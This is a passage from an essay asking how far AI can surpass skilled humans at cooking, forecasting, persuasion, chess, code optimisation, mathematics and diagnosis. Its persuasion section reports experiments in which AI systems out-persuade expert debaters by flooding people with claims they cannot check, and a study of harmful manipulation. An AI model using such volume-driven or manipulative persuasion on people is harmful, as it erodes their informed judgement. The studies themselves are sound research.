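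Some food waste, such as bones, is unavoidable, but households and shops also throw away a great deal of good food. Much of this is a planning problem: people buy too much, forget what is in the fridge, and can't think of a dinner that uses half a cabbage and some yoghurt. Language models can do this planning now. Gilbert reports that Bevan thinks AI is really good at suggesting meals from the food already on hand, budgeting a shopping list, and scheduling the preparation of a big holiday meal. Her team's survey of AI-written and student-written recipes also supports this. People rated the recipes about equal on ease, time and use of common ingredients, but slightly differently on cost, because the AI's used more expensive ingredients. They read the recipes but did not taste them, so the survey is evidence about planning, not flavour.

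The claim that cooking can improve only modestly is most convincing for the pleasure of people who already eat well. No experiment has found a recipe that contradicts Kording and Marinescu's remark about enjoyment. The broad peak in the cookie data and the importance of plain faults in the burger data also suggest that good cooks have little left to fix. The claim fits consistency in well-run kitchens too. It is wrong, or at least unproven, for nutrition, environmental damage and how well food suits individual eaters, where today's food falls well short of what is possible and cooks have to satisfy several demands at once. The claim is furthest off for labour time, because almost all of the work in a meal could in principle disappear. Whether it does depends more on progress in robotic hands than on better recipes.

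## Forecasting and persuasion: two tasks said to leave little room

There is no agreed way to score a meal, which is one reason the ceiling on cooking is so hard to find. Forecasting is easier to study because researchers can eventually check forecasts against what happened. They can also measure persuasion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor chose these two tasks to make their claim about human limits concrete, and much of the evidence on both is newer than their essay.

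### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They make this prediction particularly for teams of humans with simple automated tools.

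The word "meaningfully" lets AI win by a little, and the essay doesn't specify how much is too much. The tools have to be simple because a team with its own AI forecaster could copy the AI's answers, and then no AI could beat the team. The prediction may also allow for small human failings, including poor calibration in a forecaster. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time.) So an AI system could win a forecasting contest through better calibration alone, and it would still be arguable whether the prediction had failed.

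Self-interest matters because participants in most tests of persuasion have very little to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a set of tests in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which is a real cost, but people often give to charity voluntarily. Success in either kind of test doesn't show that an AI system could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

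### Irreducible error

A common measure of forecasting is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has probability q, given everything that anyone could find out beforehand, and a forecaster says p. Her expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

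The first part comes from her mistake and disappears if she says exactly q. The second part is the irreducible error. If a candidate has a 60% chance of winning and she says 70%, she can expect a score of 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25. A perfect forecaster can expect 0.24, only 4% better. If the candidate's chance is 95%, somebody who says 50% can expect 0.25, but a perfect forecaster can expect about 0.05. Skill therefore matters much more on questions with a nearly certain answer, provided it takes skill to see which answer that is.

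Nobody can observe q, because each election happens only once. An outcome that looks like chance to a newspaper reader may be predictable to a party official who has seen the private polls. To show that the irreducible error is large, one needs either a theory of why the outcome is unpredictable or evidence that very different forecasting methods all level off at about the same accuracy.

### Chaos and the price of precision

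Chaos is the best-developed theory of this kind. In a chaotic system, a small error in describing the present grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a growth rate that depends on the system. A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest size we can tolerate, so it lasts for

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

Better measurement reduces the initial error, but the useful length of a forecast grows only logarithmically as that error shrinks. Measuring a thousand times more precisely always adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day, and that the forecast is useless once it is off by 5 °C. It lasts 6.6 days with an initial error of 0.5 °C and 26.6 days with an initial error of 0.0005 °C. The thousandfold improvement adds 20 days, and another thousandfold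 improvement would add only 20 more.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. An error about a single thundercloud can double within hours and then spread to the surrounding weather system. Because smaller errors grow faster, each improvement in the precision of instruments extends the forecast by less than the one before, and forecasts never reach past a fixed limit. Meteorologists usually put that limit at about two weeks for forecasts of a particular day's weather.

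Machine-learning models have reopened the question. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of weather records, often beats physical simulations at forecasts of up to ten days. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions to make its forecasts as accurate as possible, and some skill lasted for more than 30 days. However, they could make these adjustments only because they already knew what the weather had done. The adjusted conditions helped another model, Pangu-Weather, much less, which suggests that the adjustments partly made up for GraphCast's own faults. Tobias Selz and George Craig had earlier found that tiny errors grow far too slowly in Pangu-Weather, so a model like it can make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Machine learning has improved forecasts within the two weeks, but these experiments don't show that anyone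 can forecast further ahead.

Some features of a chaotic system remain predictable even beyond the limit. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. It is also unclear how far the theory applies to politics. Nobody has measured λ for an election, and a small error about one voter's mood may well be cancelled out by errors about millions of other voters instead of growing.

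### Steering what you cannot predict

One reply to the argument from chaos is that agents seldom need a forecast for its own sake. A farmer can't know whether it will rain on a certain day in six weeks, but she can install irrigation and buy insurance. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in ten bounces, but he doesn't need to, because he keeps it within reach of the flippers. Sensitivity to small changes can even help, because an agent that knows which small push to make now may have a large effect later.

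One push is rarely enough. The agent's uncertainty starts growing again right away, so it has to keep checking and correcting its course before the error gets too large. If the pinball player walks away, he loses the ball. Someone who starts a clever rumour today, hoping to decide next year's election, is in much the same position, whereas a newspaper owner can respond to events every morning. Rivals can respond too, and a less intelligent opponent who reacts quickly may undo a cleverer plan that nobody is adjusting.

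Steering therefore requires continuing contact with the system, through sensors, access and time to act, which intelligence alone doesn't supply. This supports Kording and Marinescu's view that physical inputs limit what intelligence can do. It also means that a low ceiling on forecasting would not prove that AI would have little influence, because an AI system with constant access to events could steer them in small steps.

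### Markets against simple models

Sports and films provide the other kind of evidence, in which different methods stop at about the same accuracy. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves et al., 2010) compared simple statistical models with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and costs 92 cents implies a probability of 92%. Markets should be hard to beat, because anyone with a better estimate can make money by trading on it, which corrects the price.

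For American football, the researchers used a model that needs only three numbers. The home team wins 58% of the time on average, so its chance of winning is

0.58 + (home team's recent win rate − visitors' recent win rate) / 2

If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors have won 8, the model gives 0.58 + 0.125, or about 70%. For films, the model used the number of screens on opening weekend and the number of web searches in the week before. The researchers compared these models with a crude baseline that assumed the same home advantage in every football match and the same takings for every film. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

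| Method | Football: winning margin (points) | Films: opening revenue (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Crude baseline | 14.5 | 1.90 |
| Simple model | 13.7 | 0.69 |
| Prediction market | 13.3 | 0.65 |

The market was only 3% better than the simple model for football and 6% better for 97 films. It typically missed a film's takings by a factor of about 1.9 (an error of 0.65 in logarithms), compared with 2.0 for the model and 6.7 for the baseline. For nearly 20,000 baseball games, the market and the model both had an error of 0.49 in predicting the winner, compared with 0.50 for a forecaster who says 50% every time.

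Football might be a special case, because the league uses salary caps to keep teams evenly matched, so Goel and colleagues repeated the comparison for games between a winning team and a losing team. The baseline did worse, but the simple model's error was 13.5 points, still close to the markets' 13.0 and 13.2. They accepted that a small advantage can be worth a lot in betting and high-speed trading, but doubted that an improvement of a few per cent would change many decisions in business or government, where a forecast is only one uncertain input among several.

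These results show steeply diminishing returns to the information people had in 2010. They are weaker evidence about how well a perfect forecaster could do. When two methods are similarly accurate and both miss by 13 points, the remaining error may be chance, or both may lack the same information, such as an injury a team has kept secret.

One of the researchers, Daniel Reeves, still thinks forecasting is mostly chance. In July 2026, in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he argued that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather, and that AI will become only slightly superhuman at them. In a footnote he limits this claim to the next couple of years and allows that "all bets are off for an actual superintelligence". He also draws a different conclusion from Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat chess as the exception and forecasting as typical.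 Reeves expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things and regards forecasting as the exception. He compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck, arguing that AI will never be better than people at the game but that this doesn't make AI unimportant.

### How high might forecasting go?

Scott Alexander's August 2026 reply in Astral Codex Ten, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. He points out that the football market's improvement looks small only when compared with the total error. A model that accounted for which teams were playing and how good they were reduced the baseline's error by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much.

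He also thinks sports are unusually hard to predict because their organisers work to keep them that way. A constant forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The best forecasts of the football games beat that by about 0.04. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where many questions concern geopolitics, the professionals beat it by 0.13, which leaves them at about 0.12. This is good evidence that geopolitics is more predictable than football, but it doesn't show that professionals can improve much further, because nobody knows how much of their remaining error is irreducible.

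To estimate the ceiling, Alexander uses a scale on which the average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35, the best team (Samotsvety) 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. In a set of comparisons he calls anchors, he supposes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it. For each anchor, he estimates the average probability the AI would give to an event that a good prediction market puts at 50% and that then happens.

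| The AI's advance over the best people equals the advance from ... | AI's score | AI's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model to prediction market | 56 | 54% |
| Professional forecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| Human champions to chess programs | 85 | 62% |

A small rise, from 50% to 54%, can reflect a useful amount of knowledge. Suppose a forecaster looks at many markets that stand at 50%, says 64% for half the events and 36% for the others, and is right about those frequencies. Her average probability for the events that happen is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. She can give odds of nearly two to one on events the market priced at even odds, and her root mean squared error is 0.48 instead of 0.50, a 4% reduction. On the same assumptions, the other two anchors correspond to reductions of about 6% and 13%.

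The two lower anchors are therefore in the same range as the gains that Goel and colleagues considered small. Reeves and Alexander disagree more about whether such gains would matter than about how far AI might go. Even the smallest of these gains would excite Alexander, because when he consults a market, he has usually ruled out 10% and 90% already and wants to know whether something is 55% or 75% likely.

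He warns repeatedly that the arithmetic is rough. He guessed some of the scores, relied increasingly on AI for the calculations, and took Samotsvety's figures from a page he calls something of an advertisement. The scale is also uneven, since a rise from −20 to 0 represents more real progress than a rise from 0 to 20, though he thinks most of the distortion lies below zero. A more basic problem is that the anchors are based on the assumption that there is room for another advance as large as an earlier one, which is the point in dispute. They help show what a high ceiling would be worth, but they provide hardly any evidence that the ceiling is high.

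### AI systems against human forecasters

Contests between people and machines are more direct evidence. The best AI forecasters combine a general model such as Claude or Gemini with a scaffold, a program that takes the model through a long research process. Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that they would score about 31 in July 2026, compared with 36 for professionals. He extrapolated this figure from the trend for ordinary models, adding nine months of progress for the scaffold. If AI continued to gain 0.9 points a month, it would catch up with the professionals in about half a year.

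In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, people came first and second, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Luck plays a large part in these results. Partway through the summer tournament, the same system had dropped to about 40th place, and only two of the ten best people from the spring were in the top ten again. Preseen's system beat every human entrant in a separate finance tournament. Alexander concludes that the best people and the best machines are too close to tell apart, with machines perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

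None of this contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor, who set a higher standard than the Cup, which ranks individual entrants. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study of an earlier forecasting tournament, reports that markets beat the plain average of people's forecasts, but teams beat the markets once the researchers combined the teams' forecasts using simple statistics, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then adjusting the result for poor calibration. This is almost exactly a trained team with simple automated tools, so an AI system that defeats every individual in the Cup might still lose to such a team.

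A similar complaint applies to ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with people. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the expert forecasters worked alone in 2024, with many questions and little time. It adds that today's AI systems answer different questions, of a kind that their developers can now prepare for. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but a fair comparison would indeed give teams of forecasters and AI systems the same new questions.

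Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two. Continued progress well beyond the best teams would refute the prediction. A plateau near the human level would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect the limits of current AI systems rather than of forecasting itself.

AI has already made forecasting cheaper, whether or not it beats human forecasters. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely respiratory infections in the United States are to halve by 2040. It took five minutes, used $8 of credit and answered 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human expert estimated 5 to 10%, though this agreement doesn't show that any of them is right. Alexander thinks a team of human experts would take weeks to answer such a question and charge tens of thousands of dollars. One founder claims that his AI turned $35 into $2 million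 on a prediction market in seven months. Speed may explain the claimed gain, since the AI could look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week, which an equally skilled person couldn't do.

### Persuasion: debaters, canvassers and machines

Until recently, most comparisons of AI with human persuaders used ordinary people recruited online. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with much stronger persuaders. In the first three of their four experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with either a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers subtracted this group's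 change in attitude from the other participants' to measure how far each kind of persuader had moved people.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
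| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which may have been chance. The highest estimate for any individual debater or member of the public was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

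By the headroom formula, the AI's lead over the coached debaters is 4.1/9.7, or 42% of what they achieved. Persuasion by text must therefore have at least that much headroom above them, and skilled people working alone were far below the ceiling.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Its checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups the number of such claims correlated closely with persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a claim was false.

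These results support one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and weaken another. At a human pace, the AI was no better than the best-prepared people, as one would expect if those people already argue about as well as anyone can in 50 words. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that limits on human speed are irrelevant to most tasks, and in these conversations speed was apparently the whole difference. The AI's advantage might be smaller in speech, since nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. The debaters also couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. If they could have, a team with a file of prepared facts might have done much better.

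In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

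Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. To affect a vote, a campaign would need to reach people shortly before it or keep talking to them.

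### Against a person's own interest

The experiments refute the broad idea that experts are close to the limit in persuasion, at least in text between strangers, but not what Narayanan and Kapoor actually predicted. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and giving up to £1 to a children's charity is a smaller sacrifice than the £20 donation they had already dismissed as weak evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves describe the smaller donation as low-stakes.

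*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, came somewhat closer to testing self-interest. The researchers chose a policy, an investment fund or a food supplement for the AI to argue for, and a comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. Participants could then give up bonus money for a related cause, stake it on their investment plan, or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. In the investment task, the AI made people more likely to commit money than the cards did, but it had no significant effect on spending in the policy and health tasks.

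Even in the investment task, people weren't clearly acting against their own interest. They understood that their stake might double, stay the same or halve, and if those outcomes were equally likely, investing would make money on average. The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether a skilled salesman would have done as well. It does suggest that success at changing opinions is a poor guide to success at getting money, since in the policy task the AI beat the cards at changing people's views but not at getting donations.

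Resistance to persuasion also depends on what the audience knows. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had role-played the training of a language model were less likely to give in to a persuasive AI, with odds 0.58 times those of the comparison group. If half the comparison group gave in, about 37% of the role-players would. The result was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that the ceiling on persuasion can fall as people learn more about AI.

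In a decisive experiment, researchers would have to try to persuade people to do themselves serious harm, which Akbulut and colleagues rule out on ethical grounds. Fraud may provide better evidence, because victims lose real money and professional criminals are experienced. Researchers could compare how much money AI systems and human swindlers take per conversation, but they would need to know which frauds used AI and how many people refused.

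## Tasks whose ceiling lies far above human skill

Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people play chess far below the ceiling, but they regard chess as one of a few exceptions. The exceptions would matter more if they included valuable work. Speeding up code and proving theorems may also be exceptions, though the gap between people and machines is easiest to measure in chess.

### Chess

Chess players have Elo ratings, which go up when they do better than expected and down when they do worse. If one player's rating is d points above another's, her expected score per game (counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½) is

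1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists the best chess program's rating in 2024 as 3643 and the highest human rating as 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The gap of 761 points gives the program an expected score of 98.8%. In an 80-game match, Carlsen at his peak could expect about one point, for instance from two draws. The true gap may be somewhat different, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs and people earn theirs against people. The headroom formula does not apply here because Elo ratings have no natural zero.

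The gap between the best chess program and the best human used to be small. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it won two games, drew three and lost one, a score that implies a lead of about 60 Elo points, though six games are far too few to be sure. Deep Blue needed 480 specially made chips. Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, points out that Stockfish, a free program, could now easily beat Carlsen while running on a laptop. Chess programs kept improving for decades after they passed the best human, so the ceiling in chess must be well above human skill.

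A second way to measure the gap is to start the program with fewer pieces and see how much it can give up before a strong player beats it. In 2016 the program Komodo gave the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura small advantages, such as an extra pawn, in four games. It won one and drew three. In 2020 it played without one of its knights against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, a weaker player than Nakamura, and lost 5–1. So Komodo's overwhelming advantage in skill outweighed a pawn but not a knight. (It might have done better if its designers had built it for handicap games, because a program that chooses moves by calculating the best reply to each is unlikely to set traps.) The results fit Kording and Marinescu's argument quite well if we think of the pieces as the fixed inputs that intelligence has to work with.

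Some people argue that top players are closer to perfect play than to the average player. Suppose the average player has a rating of 1,000. Carlsen's peak rating was 1,882 points higher, so he would be closer to the average player only if perfect play had a rating above about 4,760. Ratings may not be able to go that high, because most experts believe that a chess game between perfect players would end in a draw. If a very good program drew 98 games out of 100 against a perfect opponent and lost the other two, the opponent would score 51%, and the rating formula would put the opponent only 7 points ahead. Large differences in understanding could therefore produce very small differences in rating near the ceiling.

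Nobody knows how close today's programs are to perfect play, but Carlsen is probably closer to it than to the average player, at least in Elo points. This does little to support premise 2, which requires a small distance between the best human and the ceiling. The average player's weakness has no effect on that distance, and Carlsen would still lose nearly every game against a perfect player.

### The range of human ability

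Human skill at some tasks varies so widely that an AI system can take decades to get from the level of a mediocre person to that of an excellent one, and it can look as if it has stalled near a human limit while it is still improving. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts human chess ratings between about 800 for a beginner and 2800 for a world champion. Programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in the 1950s, but none beat the second-highest-rated player in history until 1994. Researchers had solved the game by 2007, so its ceiling is known exactly.

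The range of human skill is wide outside games too. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. If AI could bring everyone up to the level of the best, the gains would be large even if nothing better than their work were possible, as when a home cook learns to match a restaurant's good dishes.

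We can't infer from any of this how much better than the best person it is possible to be, and AI Impacts doesn't claim that we can. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in ability whether or not brains were easy to improve.

*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a Slate Star Codex post by Scott Alexander, considers several explanations for the wide range of human skill. One of them would help predict how far machines can surpass us at a given task. Alexander imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a few operations per second however fast the computer is. Perhaps the brain plays chess in the same roundabout way, using machinery that evolved for something else. If so, machines should have the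 most room to beat us at tasks far removed from anything our ancestors did.

Alexander saw a problem with this explanation. Driving relies on vision and coordination, which evolution did give us, yet in 2017 it seemed to him that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers. So the range of human skill may be wide even in tasks that suit the brain. He also suggested that machines might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, which would put their overall performance in the human range for a while. In that case, a machine's average score would be a poor guide to how much room for improvement remains in any one part.

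### Making code run faster

Anthropic has each new Claude model it releases rewrite code that trains a small AI system. The code should run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model makes a change, runs the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

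If the original code took an hour to run, the researcher's version would take 15 minutes and Mythos Preview's would take 69 seconds. The ceiling must therefore be at least 13 times the speedup a skilled person achieves in a working day. Anthropic made these measurements on its own products, and the human figure isn't a record. A team of specialists with a month might have sped the code up by well over 4 times.

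Anthropic warns against relying on the size of the multiple, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code left. The multiple also doesn't measure the speed-up in real training. Comparing models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. The multiple rose from 3 to 52 in eleven months, so the early models' results were far below the task's ceiling. Someone who had seen only the May 2025 figures, with the model slightly behind the researcher, could easily have concluded that both were approaching a limit.

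Anthropic describes another experiment with a ceiling built into its design. It tested whether a weaker AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The scale ran from the weak model's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and a group of Claude agents closed 97%. As scores out of 100, these results put the headroom above the researchers at 77/23, or 335%, and the agents closed 96% of it.

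However, the agents had far more working time. They used a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing, whereas two people working office hours for a week put in about 80 hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Still, being able to put 800 hours into a problem within a short time is an advantage that people can match only by hiring more people.

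### Open problems in mathematics

An open mathematical problem is one that nobody has solved, so a machine that solves one has beaten the best human result so far. How impressive this is depends on how hard people had tried.

Many recent examples come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems before he died in 1996. In 1946 he asked how to arrange dots on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly the same distance apart. He thought nothing could do much better than an arrangement resembling a square grid, but in May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a family of arrangements that does much better. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, ranked this one among his top ten. He told The Indian Express (*AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here's why this matters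 beyond mathematics*) that he had been expecting a proof that Erdős was right.

In July Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample, found using Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial formulas can be run in reverse. On 1 August OpenAI presented ten more results from a model called Astra. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models are dramatically changing how mathematicians do research.

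Announcements of this kind are hard to turn into a success rate. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI executive, claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had only found solutions already in the literature. The Astra results are better supported because they came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, and none of the ten Astra results had been peer reviewed when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on them.

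eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI admitted trying other major problems without success, but not how many. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of attempts on Erdős problems that put the success rate at 1 to 2%, with most successes on the easier problems.

To get a controlled count, the research organisation Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the unsolved Erdős problems he found most interesting and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the resulting set of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026)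 keeps a running count of solutions from any source.

| Who tried | Solved, out of 68 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | One attempt each, up to $300 |
| Four other models | 0 | One attempt each, up to $300 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch's attempts | 5 | Repeated attempts, larger budgets, over $220,000 in total |
| Anyone, with or without AI, by 29 October 2026 | 17 | Mixed and partly unknown |

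Many of the 17 come from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs in October. The last row therefore isn't a success rate for any one model, and people may deserve some of the credit.

Astra's two successes in the controlled run cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. In Epoch's further attempts, it solved the first of these problems in all six tries, at costs from $47 to $271, but solved none of the other 63 conjectures in 172 attempts. The models may understand more mathematics than these scores suggest, because they also have to translate every argument into Lean. The original proof about the dots was 18 pages long, while the later Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because it has to prove a deep earlier result that the original could cite.

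So machines can't yet solve most problems of this difficulty on demand, and in that sense they aren't superhuman mathematicians. But the solved problems are evidence against premise 2 in mathematics. Most of the 68 had received a lot of attention over the past few decades, yet a machine could solve at least a few of them in less than a day. Bloom's explanation is that mathematicians tend to know one field deeply, so all of them can miss a technique from a distant field that would solve their problem. The solution to the dots problem combined ideas from distant fields. This is close to what Cunningham calls interpolation, where a model combines pieces of knowledge that no one person has all of.

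### Where engineers had already looked

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is a less dramatic case. A language model writes many variants of a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Google used it to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A poor assignment can fill a machine's memory while half its processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve found a rule that recovers, on average, about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

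Compared with a 52-fold speed-up, 0.7% is tiny, presumably largely because of the different starting points. Google's engineers had spent many years making their data centres efficient, while nobody had tried especially hard to perfect Anthropic's test code. Premise 2 concerns the best that skilled people can do, so the AlphaEvolve result is the fairer test of it and supports the ceiling argument better than anything in chess or mathematics.

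We can't tell from AlphaEvolve's gain how much room for improvement remains. A new scheduling rule can recover at most the capacity the old rule wasted. If the old rule wasted 1% of capacity, AlphaEvolve recovered most of that. If it wasted 10%, most of that capacity is still being wasted, and another search might find a rule that recovers more.

A 0.7% gain is also worth a lot of money at large scale. In a fleet of a million machines, it is equivalent to 7,000 extra machines that nobody has to buy, house or power. A company that spends $50 billion a year on computing would gain about $350 million worth of capacity each year from a rule that costs almost nothing to copy. A restaurant would hardly notice a 0.7% cut in its costs. Small improvements can also add up when they affect different parts of a system. A hundred successive gains of 0.7% would double the system's output, as long as each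 one left room for the next.

### Why machines found so much room

Chess, code and mathematics all have far more possibilities than anyone can examine. People develop a sense of what is worth trying, which works well but leaves most of the possibilities untouched. A machine can examine many more of the ones that look unpromising, and occasionally one turns out to be excellent.

Answers to these tasks are also easy to check. A chess game has a result, a program has a running time, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Adamczewski and Bloom use the term "generator–verifier gap" for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check by computer. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. Most open problems in mathematics require a general proof rather than a specific object like this pair of numbers,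 and Lean made many of those proofs easy to check too.

Machines have the largest advantage in tasks that depend on speed or memory. Newman's extreme example is multiplying 1,000-digit numbers, which takes about a million trivial steps and is work the brain is badly suited to. The processor in a cheap phone can do more of these multiplications in a second than a person could in a lifetime. He thinks chess programs have a much smaller lead because chess also involves patterns that people are good at recognising. The best programs win by combining neural networks' judgement of positions with trillions of exact calculations.

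A huge number of possibilities and a shortage of human speed or memory are reasons to expect headroom. Easy checking lets a machine find that headroom but doesn't affect where the ceiling is. A task can have a very high ceiling that no machine gets near because every attempt takes a month to score. Recipes might be like this, since the only way to check one is to cook it and find people to eat it.

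Scheduling jobs in a data centre has all the features above, but skilled people with good software had already spent years on it before AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's result suggests that the most promising tasks are also ones where people haven't yet searched very hard, or have searched in only one way.

Programs can reach the ceiling even on a task with all these advantages. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* traces the history of programs for limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. One narrowly lost to two professionals in 2007 and also beat a team of six. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta produced Cepheus, a program that no opponent can expect to beat in the long run. A more intelligent program might still win more money from weak players.

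### Two harder cases: diagnosis and writing

Medical diagnosis has only some of these features. There are thousands of diseases, and no doctor can remember all the rare ones, so a machine with a better memory should have an advantage with those. Results on ordinary photographs are encouraging. People's error rate on the ImageNet test was about 5.1%, and by 2017 the best program had roughly halved it. Many of the human errors came from confusing similar things, such as breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category existed. Doctors who have never seen a rare disease are in a similar position.

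For other patients, the records don't contain enough information to determine the diagnosis. Suppose that among 100 people with the same symptoms and test results, 70 have one illness and 30 have another. A doctor who always names the more common illness is right 70% of the time, and nobody could do better from the same information. If good doctors already do this, their accuracy on those patients can't be improved. We should therefore expect a lot of room for improvement in diagnosing rare diseases and very little in distinguishing common ones that look alike, and an average over all patients would hide this difference.

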